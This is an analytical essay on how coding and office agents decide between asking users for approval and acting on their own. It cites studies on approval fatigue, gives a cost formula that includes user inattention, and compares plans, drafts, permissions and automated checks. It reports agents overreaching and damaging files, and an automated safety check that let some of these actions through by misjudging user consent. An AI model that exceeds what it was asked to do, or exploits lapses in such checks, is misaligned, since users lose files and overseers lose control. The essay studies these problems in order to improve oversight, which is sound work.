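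Independent research also finds that people approve actions without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people read the prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

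Some users stop looking at prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine and doesn't show what the script contains. It would be understandable if users didn't read such prompts more carefully, since doing so wouldn't help much.

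Approving every request is weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or short of time. A developer who takes 50 approvals in a row to mean the user no longer wants to be asked may be mistaking fatigue for a preference.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The published figures imply that people who judged each action separately blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. They had only 18 prompts to read, about actions such as spending money or deleting something, which are easier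 to judge than a line of code.

### Adding inattention to the rule

Let *s* be the share of unwanted actions that a question stops. A careful user who understands every question has an *s* of 1, and one who approves everything has an *s* of 0. If the recipient wants the action, asking is worth *B* − *e* as before. If the recipient doesn't want it, the question fails with probability 1 − *s*, and the helper then causes the harm and wastes the effort anyway. The expected value of asking becomes

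*p*(*B* − *e*) − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) − *k*.

Subtracting the value of acting without asking shows that asking is better when

*s*(1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) > *k*.

Suppose an agent's effort is close to zero, there is a 1% chance that an action is unwanted, and a question takes half a minute. The table shows how many minutes the question saves on average, before subtracting that half minute.

| Harm of a mistake | Fully attentive user (*s* = 1) | User who catches 13.6% (*s* = 0.136) |
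|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1.0: ask | 0.14: act |
| 2,000 minutes | 20: ask | 2.7: ask |

For an attentive user, the prompt is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. That threshold rises to about 370 minutes for a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes, and to 1,000 minutes for one who catches 5%.

Inattention therefore weakens the case for asking about small risks, but it doesn't make acting any safer. When *s* is low, the best choice may be neither to ask nor to act. In the earlier example of permanently deleting 400 files without a backup, asking an attentive user was worth 265 minutes. If the user catches only 13.6% of unwanted deletions, asking is worth about six minutes, because a careless "yes" gives little protection. If the user catches less than about 12%, the agent should leave the files alone.

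Unnecessary questions can also make necessary ones less effective. If the share of harmful commands that users catch really does fall from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulate, the value of a question about a 2,000-minute harm falls from 3.4 minutes to one. Asking about 50 harmless commands would then take 25 minutes of the user's time and also make the user less likely to notice a harmful one. Some of that later damage should count against each trivial question, but a fixed *k* leaves it out.

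The formula assumes that users never refuse an action they want. If they refuse a share *r* of wanted actions, asking loses a further *rp*(*B* − *e*). This loss is probably small for people who approve 97% of prompts, but could be large for a nervous user who refuses anything that looks technical.

### When the answer is wrong

If a user approves an action carelessly, the agent does what it would have done without asking. A wrong answer to a clarification question can do more damage, because it may lead an agent that had guessed correctly to abandon its guess.

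Pathak and Krishna include this risk in their model of robots that have failed at a task. The simulated person the robots ask is right only 80% of the time. If asking costs as much as one retry, the best policy is for a robot to ask whenever it is less than 82% sure of its own diagnosis. If asking costs as much as six retries, the robot should ask only when it is less than 24% sure, and if it costs as much as ten, the robot should never ask.

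Even these imperfect answers helped a great deal because the robots' own diagnoses were so poor. Without help, none of the four models with reported results did better than always guessing the most common cause. After asking, they identified the cause 70–81% of the time, which was close to the accuracy of the person's answers.

Those answers named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the answers described what a bystander might have seen, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while the other two stayed about as accurate. In one case, the answer was that only half of an object was visible, and a model identified the cause as the robot having the wrong name for it. The simulation used fairly small models and scripted replies, so the percentages probably don't apply to current assistants. But it shows that a truthful answer can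 still fail if the helper misunderstands it.

A user who is asked about the 400 files might reply, "Anything from before the move can go." The agent may think this means the March move to a new office, when the user means the June move to new accounting software. If the agent repeats the instruction back with a date, the user can check it in a few seconds, which is well worth the time before a deletion.

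### Other ways to use the user's attention

Developers have several alternatives to asking about each action, and each reduces some costs more than others.

| Alternative | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Wasted effort and repeated interruptions | Harm from steps that the plan omits or describes wrongly |
| Standing permission | Repeated interruptions | Harm in cases the user didn't foresee |
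| Preparing a draft | Harm, because nothing takes effect yet | The helper's effort and the user's review time |
| Batching questions | Time lost to switching between tasks | Waiting, and hasty answers to a long list |
| Reporting afterwards | Waiting for approval | Any harm done before the user reads the report |
| Automated checks | Harm and interruptions | Missed actions, and doubt about what the user agreed to |

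**Approving a plan** happens early enough for the user to change the whole job. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that users read them more carefully than single commands. But this rate doesn't measure *s*, because plans may contain more that users dislike, and some rejections may be requests for a small change. A plan is also easier to judge because it concerns what the user wants, whereas a single command may mean nothing to someone who doesn't program.

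An agent's plan for the shared folder might be to rename the files by date and client and delete the duplicates. The user can easily reject this if colleagues rely on the old names. But if the agent mistakes two versions of a contract for duplicates, the plan will look sensible and the user will probably approve it. Wu and colleagues found that developers still stepped in during the work when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had requested. An agent should ask again if the job turns out differently from the plan.

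**Standing permission** lets one answer settle many later cases. In the earlier example, asking about renaming the files wasn't worthwhile because the question took five minutes and saved three on average. If one answer covers 50 similar jobs, asking once could save up to 150 minutes. This works only if the user's wishes stay the same and the permission is narrow enough, for example "You may rename files in this folder if you keep a list of the old names."

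In practice, users often grant much broader permissions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which effectively allows almost any action. A user who writes such a rule to skip prompts for one harmless script also approves every later script in that language, whatever it does.

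Non-programmers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had the opposite tendency. One group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time after counting setup time.

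They also gave less protection. This group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action separately. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at a prompt, so overly generous rules explain little of the difference. The study compared whole designs, so it can't show why these users approved more. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already made the risky decisions.

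**Preparing a draft** means doing the work before asking. This would be wasteful for a human assistant who needed four hours to rename the files, but it takes an agent very little effort, so the option has become more attractive. The user can then judge the actual email or list of file names, which is easier than judging a description.

Suppose an email to a client has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that would waste 2,000 minutes. If a user would catch 14% of such mistakes when asked "May I email the client?" but 60% when reading the draft, showing the draft saves about nine more minutes on average. That easily justifies an extra minute of reading. The 60% is hypothetical, and it would be much lower for a 40-page report that the user only skims. For a deletion, the draft is just a list of files, so it helps only if the list includes useful details, such as who last opened each file.

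**Batching questions** reduces the time people spend getting back to their own work after interruptions. If recovering from an interruption takes four minutes and answering a question takes one, ten separate questions take 50 minutes and ten asked together take 14. Agents have to wait for answers while the questions collect, so batching suits agents that have other work to do.

Wang and colleagues don't model this option, since their manager answers only one question at a time. They note that people often check in for a while and answer several questions, and they say agents should have their questions ready when such a session starts. But a long list may lead the user to approve everything at once. An agent with nine questions about file names and one about deleting a client's records should ask about the records separately.

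**Reporting afterwards** removes the wait for an answer and suits actions that are easy to undo. If the agent renames the files and sends the user a list of the old names, the user can reverse the change before many colleagues run into broken links, as long as they read the list within the hour. If nobody reads it for a month, the harm may be as large as with no report. Reporting a permanent deletion can prevent further deletions but doesn't bring back the files.

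Claude Code's automatic mode works partly on this principle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files in the current project without an automated check, because the user can review those edits later through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. Commands that could have effects elsewhere go through the check.

**Automated checks** are the only alternative in the table that can review thousands of actions without tiring anyone. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4%. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

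The check is worse at catching the mistakes that asking first is meant to prevent. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

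The check also sometimes treated an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. A user who clicks "yes" without reading may therefore make the check more lenient later, a drawback that the formula for *s* leaves out.

Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Fewer routine prompts may leave them more attention for those reviews. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. A prompt such as "Delete 400 files permanently; colleagues opened 20 of them this month" would give the user a much better chance of stopping a mistake than the command alone.
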